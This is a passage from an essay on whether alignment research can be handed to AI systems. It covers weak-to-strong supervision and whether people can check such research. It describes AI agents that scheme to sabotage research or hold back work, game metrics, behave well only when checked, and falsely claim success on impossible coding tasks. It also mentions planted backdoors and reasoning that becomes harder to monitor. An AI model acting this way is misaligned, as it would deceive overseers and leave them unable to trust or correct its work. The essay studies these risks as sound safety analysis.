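Wen and colleagues claim wider importance for their choice of problem, writing that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision "would unlock bootstrapping" on problems whose outcomes cannot be graded. They use the word more loosely than Engelbart did, but they do describe a loop.

Anthropic gives the example of planning a research project. No test can score such plans, and people can judge them, but not reliably. With people as the weak teacher and a good enough weak-to-strong method, a strong model could learn from their imperfect judgements to judge plans better than they do. Its scores could then be used to train automated researchers to plan. The agents that improved weak-to-strong supervision would have helped make their successors better at a task that previously had no reliable score to train on.

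It is hard to tell whether this has worked. Performance gap recovered is measured against a ceiling that comes from correct labels, which don't exist for a research plan. Developers would have to show that a method works on tasks that can be graded, then trust it on the others. The April results are discouraging. The best method fell from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code, and the second-best made performance worse, even though all three tasks only asked a model to choose between two labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had already warned that people would need to understand when and why such methods work before trusting them where the stakes are high.

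A general solution would have to be much more reliable than anything the agents have found. It would also have to cope with human errors, which may follow a pattern that a strong model can learn. In an online discussion of *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a commenter observed that the metrics agents optimize are "often off-target from the spirit of an alignment task". A model that had learned people's mistakes about research plans would supply a metric of this kind, and the agents' scores on it would keep rising.

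## Can people check the alignment research that AI systems do?

When no test can score a piece of alignment research, people have to judge it themselves. AI-assisted alignment will be much faster than ordinary research only if people can judge it reliably and in far less time than doing the research would have taken them.

### The case that judging is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike used examples from other fields to defend his claim that research is easier to judge than to produce. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions far easier to check than to find. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare two phones without knowing how to build one.

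Leike's main evidence about research came from an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. For papers rated highly enough for a special presentation, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

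Chance alone could produce much of the 77% agreement. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would have agreed on 62.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, two committees with 77% agreement would each reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers did better than chance, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right, since two committees with the same blind spot would accept the same bad paper.

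Leike gave some counterexamples himself. Shoppers can't test a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, and low-quality products often flood such markets. Reviewers who are afraid to run a suspicious program may find it easier to write a new one than to find a flaw hidden in the original. In alignment research, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it.

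A commenter on Leike's original proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, raised a related problem that can arise without malice. If developers select strategies that look promising to a reviewer, they also select strategies that fool the reviewer. Suppose agents produce 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. They will accept 90 sound proposals and 495 unsound ones, so only about 15% of those accepted will be sound. Producing a million proposals of the same quality would not change that proportion. Training the agents on the reviewers' verdicts could make the problem worse by teaching them which kinds of unsound proposals reviewers accept.

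### Starting with work that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed limiting this problem by starting with the research that is easiest to check. Like Leike, he wants AI systems that at least match the best human experts at alignment research.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, which includes much capability research, a score shows whether a change helped. In normal science, such as biology, people have to interpret results, but further experiments can prove them wrong. He includes mathematics in this category because people have a good record of checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements often last. Alignment research includes some of each. Researchers can run experiments to test when a model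 deceives its users, but an overall case that a new system is safe is at least partly conceptual.

Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental work first, then use large amounts of it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, agents could run many experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. The order matters because an untrustworthy AI researcher can't safely do the work needed to make itself trustworthy. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trustworthy one without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is wrong, the plan may have no safe starting point.

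People can also judge research partly by where it came from. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output, such as a paper, from judging the process that produced it. A detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent is judging the output, but is also judging the process by assuming that the suspect couldn't have invented such a good story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect, who might be able to invent it.

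This distinction weakens one of Leike's arguments. Leike argued that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. Carlsmith points out that people who review a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have no such reason with an AI system, and would then have to rely more on the paper itself.

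Developers have some ways to judge the process. They could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark. They could also look for signs of deception inside the model or read its written reasoning. But OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, and a scheming system could behave well on the problems people can mark and badly on the others.

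Carlsmith describes several ways the plan could fail even after AI systems become capable enough to do the research:

- The systems scheme, and either sabotage their research or hold back their best work.
- They don't scheme, but people can't evaluate their work well enough. The systems may then play to the reviewers' biases, cheat on the measure, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.
- Developers have too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or don't put in the effort needed to make the systems good at it.
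- Developers get a trustworthy automated researcher but don't give it enough time or computing power.
- No amount of research at the level of the best human experts is enough to align a superintelligence.

Carlsmith has no clever answer to the shortages of data, effort and time beyond doing the work and slowing capability development to make time for it. He would first try to prevent or detect scheming. He would consider using scheming AIs only temporarily, and only for work that people can check very thoroughly. Most of the essay is about evaluation, where he thinks experimental research gives people a good chance of success.

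### How honest agents could give false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful about evaluation. They argue that a team of AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents is scheming.

The difficulty is with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. People judge some of these well without being able to explain how, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, meaning that people tend to make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many tasks of this second kind, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about a far more capable one.

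An agent that learns this task from people's judgements will also learn their mistakes. If researchers consistently put too much trust in such experiments, so will the agent. Training corrects only the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly the kind reviewers are worst at finding. People with the same habits of thought then review the agent's papers and find them convincing.

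Nineteenth-century physicists shared an error of this kind. They widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they lacked evidence for it. Even two reviewers at the time would probably have seen nothing wrong with a paper that assumed the aether existed. An AI system trained to win their approval would have learned to assume it too.

Adding reviewers therefore helps only if they have different blind spots. In the example with 10,000 proposals, a second group of equally good reviewers with unrelated blind spots would cut the unsound proposals from 495 to about 25 and keep 81 of the 90 sound ones. A second group with exactly the same blind spots would accept all 495 again.

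Agents can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names its test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. In an invented example, developers start with a 20% probability that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the results are independent, the ten papers reduce the probability to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, the papers would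 be equally reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The probability is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and more papers based on the same theory could not lower it below 2.4%.

Direct evidence that agents mislead reviewers in this way is still limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but predict that these errors will become harder to catch as agents take on harder work.

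Physicists eventually corrected their mistake, after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on the same kind of correction, because they may discover their error only by observing a dangerous agent that is already in use.

Leike is more optimistic about second chances. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him, now head of Anthropic's alignment science team, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". His argument is convincing for failures that appear while models are still weak enough to contain. After the break-ins of July 2026, for example, the companies could identify what had gone wrong and change their training. The argument is much less convincing for an error that stays hidden until an agent can do irreversible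 harm.

### Would better tests be enough?

Developers can reduce this problem by giving agents only tasks that can be graded, as Anthropic did in its two studies. A persuasive paper doesn't raise an agent's score on a hidden test, so the reviewers' blind spots matter less. But someone still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing. An honesty test might reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know a historical date, when the developers need to know whether it would admit to sabotaging an experiment.

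A poor choice of test can do more damage than a poor paper, because agents may run thousands of experiments to improve their scores on the test. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design tests themselves one day, and a flaw in a test would then affect all the research that used it. People can make this mistake too. According to Watson, ARC's managers had perceived the network's needs "in NLS terms", so they could have met every target they set themselves and still disappointed their users.

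Carlsmith accepted part of this point in the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He agreed that researchers must understand what they are trying to measure well enough to notice when one measurement captures it better than another. But he thought they could keep checking their interpretations against a wide range of experiments. If so, people who use tests still have to make fuzzy judgements, but far fewer. A team could spend months choosing ten good tests, but it could never spend that long on each of ten thousand papers. It would have to choose the tests carefully, because all of the agents' work would depend on those ten decisions.

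AI systems could also help people make the judgements that remain. Leike reported that a model trained to criticise answers helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The task was not hard for people, so the result may not apply to research at the limit of their understanding. Another approach is to divide a difficult question into parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful if the parts are easier than the whole, but some parts will still be fuzzy. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when one mistaken assumption could affect several of them, as in the ten papers.

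Researchers can test some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help with questions that an expert can answer, and measuring how often they reach the expert's conclusion. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to help find them. Such experiments would show which review methods work when somebody knows the right answer. They can't directly show whether those methods work when nobody does, but a method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for harder problems.

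### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the people who commission the work. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he refers to a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment research to an AI system will be in the client's position. A more expert system doesn't solve the problem, because they still won't know what they need or which questions to ask.

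In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. But the model has only predicted what text would usually follow such a question. Its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work, and the check for deception did not detect this.

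Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and he thinks the people involved will often fail to notice them. They then can't improve by trial and error, because they don't know there is anything to fix. He advises anyone who hopes to automate alignment research to learn more about alignment first, especially the problems that would arise with systems much smarter than people. He says even partial knowledge would help.

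A reviewer of the post replied that Wentworth had neglected the main reason for hope, which is that people can often understand an idea they could never have invented. The reviewer thought outsourcing could be somewhat useful to a cautious team that moved one step at a time and considered each proposal at length. A reckless company, though, might ask its AI system for advice and get a reckless plan.

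Both positions imply that an automated researcher is more useful to people who understand the subject, so companies that expect to automate alignment research have a reason to train more human specialists now. Leike's examples of supplements and phones suggest the same thing, since buyers do well when they can tell whether a product works. The remaining disagreement is about how much alignment researchers currently understand. Wentworth thinks they understand too little about the systems that matter most.

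### Why start early?

Despite the difficulty of checking, Carlsmith argues against waiting for better methods before automating any safety work, mainly because capability researchers are unlikely to wait. He is most worried about a future in which AI systems do most of the capability research while safety still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build and a year to make safe, and automation cuts only the building time, to three months. Developers could then build four generations in the time people need to make one safe.

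Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a more practical case in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). He wanted developers to be able to use each system, as soon as it was ready, to make the next one safer. He distinguished between automating a procedure that people have designed and automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. He thought the systems of 2025 could already do much of the first but probably not the second.

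One of his examples is a model that watches other models for dangerous behaviour. Before a new model arrives, the safety team would prepare tests of whether it hides its abilities or would cooperate with the models it is supposed to watch. If the new model passed, it could start work immediately. The team would gain from better models without rebuilding everything, as programmers do when they switch a coding tool to a newer model.

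Other preparations take time even with AI help. Hobbhahn mentions physical security, changes to an organisation's habits and internal agreement on who gets computing power. He also wants researchers to write down well-defined projects and good measures of progress in advance, because people will have little time to think about them once automated researchers produce thousands of proposals. He expects later systems to make almost all of this early work obsolete but thinks a head start of a few months or years would be worth it, which is similar to Engelbart's reason for accepting rough early tools.

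Hobbhahn rejects the plan of building a highly capable system and asking it to "solve alignment", partly because people who hadn't thought about how to evaluate its answer might be unable to tell whether it was any good. Automating simple procedures early would give people practice at checking agents' work while mistakes still do relatively little harm. It wouldn't make the fuzzy judgements easier, but it would free some of people's time for the judgements that agents can't yet make reliably.

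### What checking does to the speed of each loop

By the human-share formula, a team that drops human checks can work faster whatever it is researching. A capability team can often do without them, since it can usually tell from its scores when a model is worse. An alignment team would gain just as much speed, but it is trying to produce an agent that people have good reason to trust, and the checks provide much of that reason. Without them, the team would know less about whether to use its next agent.

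But people don't have to approve every step. Carlsmith describes automated research that continues while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. This would save most of the time agents spend waiting. This approach is reasonable for experiments that a team can stop or discard, but not for a decision to give a more capable agent new powers, because people might find the problem too late to reverse the decision.

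Making checks faster would help more than doing fewer of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, from which another agent could predict the original conclusions without seeing the rest of the research. People could then study those few experiments closely instead of skimming thousands. This would not show that the original conclusions were right, so people would still need to look for assumptions shared by all of the research.
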